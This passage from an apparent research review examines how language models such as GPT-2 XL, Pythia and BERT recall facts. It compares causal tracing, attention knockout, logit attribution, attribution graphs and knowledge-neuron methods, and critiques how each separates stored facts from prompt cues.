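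Their attempts to detect the errors are better evidence. They trained classifiers to separate correct answers from errors using the model's internal vectors, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For LLaMA, classifiers using the final token's vector scored 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.69 on associated ones. Classifiers using the last subject token's vector scored 0.91 and 0.65.

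Familiarity also seems to matter. Among the subjects with the most page views, 52% of the answers were correct and 14% were associated errors, compared with 5% and 1% among those with the fewest. PRISM's network might therefore separate famous subjects from obscure or invented ones well, yet be unable to tell recall from a loose association with a famous subject. This has not been tested in GPT-2 XL. The Eiffel Tower prompt requires telling recall from association, because the model has undoubtedly come across the tower.

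### Recall and stock phrases

A model can also complete a sentence because it has seen the same string of words many times. An informal experiment that grew out of a course project compared this kind of regurgitation with factual recall in GPT-2 XL. It used about 40 handmade prompts of three types: strings such as ".co.uk" and the digits of pi, English stock phrases such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and facts such as the capital of Wales.

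In each prompt, the experimenter added noise to one token and then restored the running vectors one at a time. In the lower layers, restoring the noisy token's own vector brought back the answer. Higher up this stopped working, and restoring the final token's vector worked instead. The layers where this change occurs show roughly when attention carries the relevant information to the end of the prompt:

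| Type of prompt | Layers where the change occurs |
|---|---|
| Strings that are not English | about 7–13 |
| English stock phrases | about 15–22 |
| Facts | about 25–35 |

The model relies on the earlier tokens to complete both stock phrases and facts, but it seems to use those tokens sooner when it only has to continue a familiar string.

The experimenter also traced the Eiffel Tower prompt. GPT-2 XL gave "Paris" a probability of about 93%, and adding noise to "Eiffel" cut this to about 10%. Restoring the last token of "Eiffel" helped most from about layer 10 to layer 20, and restoring the prompt's final token helped from about layer 30. This pattern is closer to the one for the other facts than to the one for the stock phrases, which is some evidence that GPT-2 XL does more than repeat a memorised sentence.

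This isn't strong evidence, because the sample was tiny and the three types of prompt differ in other ways. The factual prompts tend to have more words between the noisy token and the end of the prompt, and GPT-2 XL usually gave higher probability to the endings of the stock phrases. A few checks suggested that distance made little difference, but the difference in probability was harder to rule out as an explanation. The noise was also about five times as strong as in the original tracing experiments. The pattern was the same with somewhat weaker or much stronger noise, but at the original strength some restorations lowered the answer's probability, which made the averages hard to compare.

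Late timing doesn't indicate a learned fact either. In some brief further tests, facts the model had made up produced traces very similar to those of true facts, which fits Cheang and colleagues' results.

### A false statement in the prompt

Another way to separate two routes is to write a prompt for which they give different answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, put a false statement before the sentence to be completed, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model should answer "Google" if it copies from the context and "Apple" if it recalls what it learned in training.

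Ortu and colleagues built 10,000 such prompts from CounterFact for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. The model ranked the false word above the true one 96% of the time. They then calculated how much each attention head directly added to the logits of the two words at the final position. Several heads added more to the logit of the false word. Two heads in the last two layers added more to that of the true word, and together they accounted for about 70% of everything that heads directly added to the true word's logit over the false one's.

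These two heads mostly attend to "Google" and lower its logit, while adding less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Removing the heads instead lowered it to 0.65%. The heads strongly affect whether the model gives the true answer, but they do so by lowering the logit of the false word, so finding them does not locate the association between the iPhone and Apple.

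Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress only false statements. They replaced the false word with the true one, so that the prompt stated twice that Apple developed the iPhone, and strengthened the same heads. The share of correct answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of five and below 70% with a multiplier of ten. The heads suppress copying in general, even when copying would give the right answer.

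The 96% also depends heavily on wording. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, turned the second sentence into a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the true answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% on a similar set of prompts in the original format. Ortu and colleagues got about the same increase by changing the heads. Much of copying's apparent advantage over recall therefore seems to come from the prompt repeating the sentence word for word.

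### When the subject contains the answer

The design has a flaw inherited from CounterFact. Many of the subjects are products whose names include the maker, such as the "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". A model can copy "Honda" from the subject just as it can copy the false word from the first sentence, so a true answer doesn't show that the model recalled the fact. Campregher and colleagues found the true answer inside the subject's name in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts.

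They then split the prompts by whether the name contained the true answer, and strengthened the two heads by a factor of ten. GPT-2 small gave the true answer 71% of the time with this hint and 23% without it. Without the hint, 45% of the answers were neither the true word nor the false one, so suppressing the false word often left the model without a good alternative.

The same flaw affects conclusions about where the model stores a fact. Ortu and colleagues converted the vectors at each position into logits and found that, in early layers, the true answer scored highest at the subject. They took this as a sign that the model encodes the fact there. Dotsinski and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where the subject usually begins with the maker's name, but not for arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer. When the subject contains the answer, as "Honda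 Aviator" does, a high score there is weak evidence of stored knowledge.

Selecting prompts that a model answers correctly may make the problem worse. In the set that Ortu and colleagues built for Pythia 6.9B, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, only 29% of the subjects contained the answer. Campregher and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small knows fewer facts, so more of the prompts it answers correctly are ones it can answer without knowing the fact. The selection was also less strict than Ortu and colleagues intended. Dotsinski and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the prompts without the false statement and found that its top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000.

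Prompts like these are still in use. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) illustrates its method with "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the true answer is "Virginia" and the foil is "Milan". Even with such prompts removed, a correct answer may not come from recall. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on 23% of hint-free prompts, but the template or a subtler cue in the name could still have supplied it. Putting an invented product into both sentences, as PRISM does with its subjects, would show how often the model completes "was developed by" with "Apple" when it has no fact about the product to recall.

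## Splitting the prediction by attention head and source word

Comparing sets of prompts can show that GPT-2 XL processes recalled facts differently from guesses. Explaining its answer to a single prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower one, requires finding out what "Eiffel Tower" and "is located in the city of" each contributed to "Paris". Earlier words can influence the final "of" only through attention, so researchers have tried cutting particular attention links and adding up what each attention head contributes to the final position.

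### Cutting attention links

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls the cutting method attention knockout. Before a head at "of" turns its scores into attention weights, the method sets the scores of chosen tokens to minus infinity, so those tokens get zero weight and the other tokens share all of it. Geva and colleagues applied this to all heads in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, and in five at a time in GPT-J. They used CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

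Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers removed up to 60% of the answer's probability. Blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers removed 35–45%. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. GPT-2 XL's answer usually stayed the same when "of" could attend to only that one of the name's tokens, while blocking it typically removed 50–100% of the probability.

The 60% drop is partly due to the subject's position. GPT-2 XL predicts poorly whenever the final token can't read the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, and in many prompts the first token belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token readable, blocking the subject caused a drop of at most 40%. Information about the subject can also reach the final token through the words in between, so a small drop doesn't prove that the subject was unimportant. The averages also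 combine recall with other ways of reaching the answer, because these are the same 1,209 prompts in which Saynova and colleagues found many probable shortcuts.

### From name to answer in three steps

Geva and colleagues explain their results with a three-step account:

1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention moves information about the relation to the final token.
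3. Attention in later layers uses that information to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

To test for enrichment, they compared the vector at the last subject token with the output vocabulary, as if it were the final vector of the prompt. For Iron Man, the top tokens after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero reduced it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

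This is good evidence that early MLPs supply words related to the subject, but "related" is defined loosely to include any word that occurs near the subject on Wikipedia. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

For the extraction step, Geva and colleagues checked whether the token whose score attention raised most at the final position in each layer was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the highest-ranked tokens there.

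Geva and colleagues also examined the heads' weights to see which output tokens each input token would promote. In 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's weights mapped a token of the subject's name directly to the answer. They conclude that attention weights, too, encode factual associations.

The examples suggest that attention heads store cues from names as well as facts. One head in GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple", which is a fact about iPods. But another maps "van" to "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", and Geva and colleagues list it as the source of the answer for Philippus van Limborch, a Dutch theologian. A third head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "oglu" to "Turkish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese". A model could use these name cues without having learned anything about the person. The analysis is approximate, because in a real run the heads receive processed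 vectors and not raw tokens. Still, it shows that a cue and a fact can be stored in the same kind of weights and reach the answer by the same path.

### Adding up the logits

Direct logit attribution uses the fact that every component adds its output to one running vector. If $c$ is what a component adds at the final position, $u_v$ is the stored output vector for token $v$, and $s$ is the factor by which the model rescales the final vector, then

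$$z_v \approx \sum_c \frac{c \cdot u_v}{s}$$

so the logit of "Paris" is a sum of shares, one for each head and each MLP. (The sum also includes the final token's starting vector, and the approximation leaves out some constants.) The factor $s$ depends on all the components together, but for one prompt it is a single number, and the method treats it as fixed.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda took this one step further. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the words it reads:

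$$c_{\text{head}} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, W h_k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attention weight on word $k$, $h_k$ is the rescaled vector at that word, and $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The head's share of a logit therefore splits into one part for each word. Here is an invented head at the final "of" in the Eiffel Tower prompt:

| Word read | Attention weight | Added to "Paris" | Added to "Rome" |
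|---|---|---|---|
| "Tower" | 0.6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| "city" | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
| Others | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole head | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

The head raises the score for "Paris" by 2.4 points, and a quarter of that comes from "city". But "city" raises the score for "Rome" by the same amount, so the head's 1.5-point boost to "Paris" over "Rome" comes entirely from "Tower".

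### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as the sport someone plays, the country a landmark is in and the main nutrient of a food. They kept prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and left out those where the answer was part of the subject's name. They did most of the work on Pythia-2.8b, an open model.

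They called a head a subject head for a given relation if, on average, the subject's words contributed more than ten times as much through it as the relation's words did. They called it a relation head if the ratio was reversed, and mixed if it fell in between. They concede that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads extract much the same attributes whatever the question. One still raises the score of "basketball" substantially when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of many plausible answers, such as a range of countries, without raising the right one in particular. Each raises some answers more than others, but this pattern hardly changes with the subject, as expected of prompt bias inside a model. MLPs at the final position behave much like relation heads. Mixed heads both extract the subject's attributes and raise plausible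 answers to the question.

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, after Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lowered it. Relation heads and MLPs together supplied more than half of the logit, but they give much of the same boost to wrong answers of the right type. Their share of the preference for France over Italy is therefore far smaller, and their share of the logit does not measure how much the template contributes to the model's choice.

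The importance of each group also varies by relation. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the subject heads' direct contribution to the output, the loss for "is in the country of" rose from 0.51 to about 1.79, which means the typical probability of the right country fell from 60% to 17%. For sports, the same removal lowered the typical probability of the right answer only from 51% to 45%.

All these figures are for Pythia-2.8b. Chughtai and colleagues also examined GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, though more briefly and only on sports and countries, and again found all three types of head.

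### Does the model select or add?

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that models recall facts largely by addition. For example, the subject heads might add 3 to the logits of "Paris", "France" and "iron", while the relation heads and MLPs add 3 to "Paris", "Rome" and "London". "Paris" then has 6 and the others have 3, so "Paris" is about 20 times as likely as any one of them.

If the model works this way, recall and the template both contribute to the answer "Paris". The model needs the part from the subject to choose Paris over Rome, and the part from the relation to choose Paris over France. In an experiment with Rome as the foil, the whole preference for Paris would therefore seem to come from the subject, while with France as the foil it would seem to come from the relation. The extra preference that appears only when subject and template occur together would be zero for either foil, even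 though the model answers correctly.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) contains a proof that a similar division of labour is enough to predict every answer correctly in a one-layer, attention-only toy model. A relation head adds up all the attributes of the requested type, and a subject head filters out the ones that don't belong to the subject. The proof doesn't show that GPT-2 learned anything like this.

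Pure addition, however, would also give "Paris" for "The Eiffel Tower has a replica in the city of", because that prompt also calls for a city. The model would get the type of answer right but rely on the subject having only one strong associate of that type, which is hard to distinguish from a loose association. This would also explain the error that Cheang and colleagues describe, in which newer models name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Chughtai and colleagues' relations don't seem to include two that ask for different cities, or different countries, of the same subject, so their data can't settle the matter.

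In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation reaches the final token first and then determines what the later heads extract, so the model could give different cities for the two questions. But their evidence fits addition nearly as well. Blocking the subject reduced the share of prompts with an extraction from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking the other words reduced it to 31.5%. If attention's output is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the relation, removing either part could stop the answer from ranking first. Addition could also explain Agarwal's transplants in newer models, where combining a question about a language with a prompt about France produced "French", which is both a language and a word associated with France.

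Stronger evidence would be a head that attends more to the subject when the relation matches the attribute that head extracts. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few such cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples. On current evidence, addition explains more of these models' behavior, but nobody seems to have run the replica test on GPT-2 XL's heads.

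### Later words already contain the subject

To read the split by source word as subject against template, one has to assume that the words after the subject carry only the relation. Chughtai and colleagues' own figures show that they carry more. The table gives what one mixed head in Pythia-2.8b added to the right answer's logit:

| Subject | Answer | From the subject's words | From "is in the country of" |
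|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower | France | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| The Colosseum | Italy | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| The Taj Mahal | India | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The words "is in the country of" are the same in all three prompts, but the head's output from them favours France in one, Italy in another and India in the third. Earlier layers must have copied information about the landmark to the positions of these words, so it would be wrong to count the 0.42 as the template's contribution.

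In the larger Pythia-6.9b, a head that attends only to the relation's words raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. Choe and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated causal tracing with one-token subjects. In all the models they tested this way, the word just after the subject became more important, perhaps because the model can assemble little information about the subject within a single token.

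When the subject comes first, the subject-sourced part contains nothing from the template, although the relation can affect how much attention "Tower" gets. The relation-sourced part may contain information from both the subject and the template. Even the subject-sourced part can't show whether the prediction comes from a learned fact or a name cue, since both come from the same words.

### Components that act through other components

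Direct logit attribution also counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. The MLPs that enrich the vector at "Tower" add nothing directly to the one at "of", so they get no share of the prediction, however much the answer depends on them.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the output of the first layer's MLP at the final position in GPT-2 small with its output from another prompt. After "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's top answer was "Yahoo". When they used the MLP output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" dropped from 1st to 95th. Across 500 pairs of prompts, swapping this MLP's output changed the preference for the right answer more than swapping that of any other layer component, but direct logit attribution ranked this MLP only 11th of 24.

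To find out what the MLP carries, they compared swaps between prompts that shared a relation, a subject or neither. The numbers below are the mean squared change in the logit difference, divided by twice its ordinary variance:

| Prompts share | First layer's MLP | Attention in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| The relation | 0.081 | little change |
| The subject | 0.172 | 0.014 |

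The early MLP mostly carries the relation and the late attention layer mostly carries the subject, which matches the order Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. The early result is not very surprising, because the first MLP's input is little more than the final word and one layer of attention, so swapping its output partly amounts to replacing "by" with "in". The swap's effect is mostly indirect, since 82% of it disappeared when Guo and colleagues held the late layers' outputs at their original values. Measuring only the direct share can therefore badly understate what the relation contributes.

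### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs follow such indirect paths back to the words of the prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the version that most recent work uses. An MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the MLPs that has far more units, called features, with only a few active at a time. People can often label a feature, for example as "basketball". The graph for a prompt shows how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. To make these contributions add up exactly, the method keeps the attention weights fixed and includes error nodes for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce.

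Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this to an 18-layer model that completed "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", with 65% probability. The graph had two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that raise basketball, football and other sports. The other ran from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". This result looks much like the additive account, though it comes from a different method and a different model.

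A graph describes the substitute model, so its paths are only hypotheses about the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group greatly weakened "basketball" but affected the other group comparatively little, as expected if the paths are parallel.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They also saw a more direct association alongside this two-step reasoning, so one run can contain both.

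Another case from Lindsey and colleagues suggests that a familiar name can be enough to produce an answer, even when the model doesn't recall a correct fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active for people it recognises, and these suppress its tendency to say it can't answer. The features were active when they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model named a famous paper that he didn't write.

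These interventions are cruder than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a whole group of features, over whichever range of layers had the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues needed to change the features about known names by amounts large compared with the features' normal activity, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

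The error nodes contain some of what remains unexplained. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. For factual recall, a larger omission is attention. A graph shows what information moved from "Tower" to "of", but not why a head attended to "Tower". Selective extraction and addition differ in whether the relation directs that attention, and the suppression tests can't show whether it does because they also keep attention fixed.

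None of these factual graphs come from GPT-2. Researchers have trained substitutes for GPT-2's MLPs. In a joint review by several AI organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors report that features carried about 72% of the influence with one design. More basically, they note that a graph traces one run, so it can't directly show how a model stores facts in general.

### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

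In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tried to better isolate the stored fact by changing it. They edited Google's Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared the graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit. Because the wording doesn't change, features that depend only on the template should mostly stay the same.

The features that disappeared were mainly at the final token in layers 15–25, with some at "in the". One had been most active on "Grand Palais at Paris", and others concerned the Louvre and the French Revolution. New features appeared for Rome, Roman antiquity and the papacy. Some were at the last subject token in layers 7–10, but the edit had changed the weights in that part of the network, so their position is little evidence of where the original fact was.

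Friedman and Song then changed the selected features in the unedited model, using 24 edits. Strengthening the top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen only for their influence on that answer. Their selection was no better than choosing by influence for suppressing the old answer (−42.4 against −41.3), and it was worse with a stricter filter. Comparing graphs therefore helped find features that could produce "Rome", but helped little in finding those that had produced "Paris".

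The substitute also matched the edited model less well. After the Eiffel Tower edit, features carried only 49% of the influence back to the prompt. Some of the highest-ranked features also appeared in a dozen unrelated edits and had no clear meaning, which suggests that they came from the editing method and were unrelated to Paris or Rome.

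## Attribution to single neurons, and whether it survives rewording

Attribution graphs use features in place of the MLPs' neurons, but earlier work looked for facts in the neurons themselves. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) argued that a handful of neurons express a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They tried to separate the fact from its wording by phrasing the same question in several ways. Instead of GPT-2, they studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons.

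### How the search works

Dai and colleagues look only at neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the corresponding position is the final "of", not "Tower". They score neuron $i$ in layer $l$ with integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's value on prompt $x$, and $P_x(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $w$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from off to its observed value, and the integral averages the slope of the probability along the way. Multiplying by $\bar{w}$, the distance travelled, turns the average slope into a total change. If only this neuron moves, the score is exactly

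$$P_x(\bar{w}) - P_x(0)$$

which is the probability that the answer would lose if the neuron were off. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced slopes. For the earlier curve $\tanh(3h)$ at $h = 1$, that gives 0.92, close to the true change of 0.995, which gradient × activation badly underestimates.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, does not address interactions between inputs. This matters here because two neurons that can each produce "Paris" alone would both score zero. The paper also claimed that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples, and they prove uniqueness under different sets of axioms. These theorems take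 the baseline as given, but the choice matters. With a baseline of zero, a neuron that is active on almost every token gets credit for all of its usual output, whatever the prompt is about.

The scores then go through two filters:

1. For each wording, keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score.
2. Keep only the neurons that pass in more than 70% of the wordings. Raise or lower this cutoff in steps of five percentage points until the facts of a relation have two to five neurons on average.

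The second filter is meant to remove the template's influence by averaging over templates. Dai and colleagues expected this to eliminate neurons for syntax or particular words, leaving those that express the fact. They used 34 relations from ParaRel, with an average of 8.63 templates each, and ended up with 4.13 neurons per fact. That number is small partly because they adjusted the cutoff until they got it.

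### Turning the neurons off and up

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% of its value on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed it by less than 2% in either direction.

The first result, that the answer loses probability when high-scoring neurons are set to zero, is expected because the score already measures that loss. Doubling the neurons' activations is a better test because it takes them beyond the range the score covers. But both tests measure only how much the neurons affect the answer, and a neuron that responds to the prompt's wording can also have a large effect.

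A test on web text is more relevant to recall. For each fact, Dai and colleagues collected sentences containing both the subject and the object, and hid the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these sentences, compared with 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject and had a random word hidden. For Ireland and Dublin, activation was highest on sentences that called Dublin the capital, and lowest on one that called it Ireland's famed city and recommended a "Dublin experience".

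This is probably the strongest evidence for the original claim. The wordings came from outside the templates, and neurons that responded only to a loose association between Ireland and Dublin should have activated in both kinds of sentence. It still doesn't show that the neurons respond to the whole triple, because a neuron that responds to "capital" would behave the same way. The comparison of averages is weaker evidence than the examples, since the hidden word was the answer in one set and an arbitrary word in the other.

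Dai and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the neurons are specific to the relation. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When they removed the 20 neurons that recurred most often among birthplace facts, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) rose by 106.6% on birthplaces and by 1.1% on other relations.

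### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the search on sentences with no fact to recall, such as "Carl cures those horses", where the plural noun requires "those" instead of "that". They took 283 pairs of a determiner and a noun and put each pair into 1,000 different sentences. In BERT, one neuron in the tenth layer passed the filters for every pair with "these" or "those", and one in the eleventh layer passed for most pairs with "this" or "that". Neither neuron appeared for pairs of the other grammatical number.

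The filter was supposed to discard syntactic neurons, but these survived 1,000 changes of context because the grammatical pattern was the same in all of them. Rewording a prompt filters out only neurons that respond to something the rewording changes. The usual ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is all name the tower, call for a city, and probably favor famous capitals. A neuron for any of these features could recur as reliably as a neuron for the fact.

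Turning off the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, as expected. It had a similar effect on "scattered", which often precedes a plural noun but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron reflects word co-occurrence more than a rule of grammar. Turning it off rarely changed whether the model chose the right determiner, and accuracy in the most affected set fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which neuron edits to GPT-J produced the new answer for only 1.66% of CounterFact facts. They argue that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

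They also searched the smallest version of GPT-2, but left out determiners because GPT-2 can't use a noun that comes after the blank. For verbs that agree with a singular subject, the same five neurons appeared in four sets of sentences, two of which had a distracting noun between subject and verb. Suppressing these neurons made singular verbs less likely but barely changed the likelihood of plural verbs.

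These results don't rule out factual neurons. A network can have neurons for both grammar and facts, and a search aimed at grammar should find the grammar neurons. Turning off one neuron out of 36,864 flipped few predictions, but this is weak evidence against storage because other neurons may serve the same function.

The parallel between facts and grammar is also looser in GPT-2 than in BERT. Niu and colleagues measured how similar the pattern of neuron scores was from prompt to prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BERT, grammar scored 0.55–0.67, well within the range for facts. In GPT-2, the four grammatical sets they could test scored 0.15–0.24, and all 34 factual relations scored higher, at 0.27–0.76. The published table lists both the relation codes and the neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 in alphabetical order, so individual rows may be mislabelled, but this does not affect the overall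 range. The result somewhat favours Dai and colleagues, although rewordings of one fact also share more words than unrelated sentences do.

### Neurons that recur for every fact

High similarity could simply mean that some neurons in GPT-2 score highly on almost any prompt. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied integrated gradients to the last MLP of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 by score on at least 16 of the prompts. At least three of the eight are active on more than three quarters of all tokens, so a baseline of zero may well inflate their scores.

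Four of these eight also appear in Niu and colleagues' lists of neurons for grammar in GPT-2. Neurons 1611, 2044 and 2910 are on the list for choosing "himself", and neuron 2173 is on the list for singular verbs. Keeping only neurons that recur across rewordings doesn't remove neurons like these, because they also recur across facts. A search in GPT-2 also needs to check that a neuron isn't selected for other facts. Dai and colleagues made that comparison in BERT and found little overlap between relations, so the problem may be worse in GPT-2.

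When Balogh turned off each prompt's top 20 neurons together, the probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it fell clearly for only one prompt. Balogh concludes that the neurons direct the flow of information instead of storing facts. But the result is odd, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either the ranking included strong negative scores, or the neurons interact so much that their separate scores poorly predict their joint effect.

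Balogh also summed the output of the layer's roughly 3,040 other neurons and checked which words the total favoured. The right answer was among the top ten for 18 of 160 facts, and for none of the 15 capitals. The successes tended to be phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second". The MLP at this layer seems to help more with completing phrases than with recalling arbitrary facts. The model could still recall facts in the middle layers at the last subject token, which Balogh did not test.

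### When the question changes its wording

Dai and colleagues assumed that rewordings of a fact share neurons, and used this to choose which ones to keep. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how far the assumption holds in GPT-2 and two Llama models, using 27,610 facts from ParaRel. For each fact, they calculated

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{number of neurons found for any wording}}$$

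and called the fact consistent if this exceeded 0.1. With Dai and colleagues' attribution method, the results were:

| Model | Consistent facts | Average $CS$ of these | Average $CS$ of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 40% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Even for GPT-2's "consistent" facts, about four fifths of the neurons turned up for only one wording. Two other attribution methods gave similar figures.

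However, neurons unique to one wording lower $CS$ even when other neurons appear for every wording. Suppose a fact has eight wordings and each yields five neurons, two that appear every time and three unique to that wording. That makes 2 + 8 × 3 = 26 different neurons, so $CS$ is 2/26, or 0.08. The fact would count as inconsistent, although it has the kind of stable core that Dai and colleagues look for.

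To test whether such cores matter, Chen and colleagues erased the weights of the neurons found with one wording and then tried the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the erasure in GPT-2 worked about equally well on the original wording for consistent facts (0.55) and inconsistent ones (0.50). On the other wordings, it scored 0.47 for consistent facts but only 0.09 for inconsistent ones. If an answer had depended mainly on a shared core, erasing that core should have damaged the answer under every wording.

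Erasing the neurons of all wordings together raised the score on rewordings of inconsistent facts to 0.60, but it tripled GPT-2's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues got a better trade-off by selecting neurons with a high average score and little variation across wordings, which resembles Dai and colleagues' filter. This gave 0.40 on the rewordings and raised perplexity by only 10%. So averaging over wordings finds neurons that can be reused across wordings, at least across those included in the average.

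Chen and colleagues propose replacing knowledge localization with "query localization". In their account, the neurons for an inconsistent fact are tied to the query, meaning the fact as worded in one prompt, and attention selects which of them become active. When they weakened the strongest attention links, the activations of the query's neurons fell along with the answer's probability. This is unsurprising given the architecture, because the MLPs at the final position receive all their information about earlier words through attention. The erasure results are better evidence that location depends on wording.

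They don't rule out that the fact is stored in a fixed place. The model could use different neurons at "of" for different wordings to read out the same association stored at "Tower". If the subject comes first, rewording the rest of the sentence can change how much a neuron at "Tower" affects the output, but not how active it is. Its activation would therefore pass a stability test whether the neuron encoded the tower's location or only responded to the name.

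### Neurons for a subject, neurons for a relation

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) kept the subject of a fact fixed and changed the relation, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each of 200 well-known entities, they looked for the neuron with the strongest and steadiest activation at the last token of the name. They searched seven models, none of them GPT-2, and got the clearest results in Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers.

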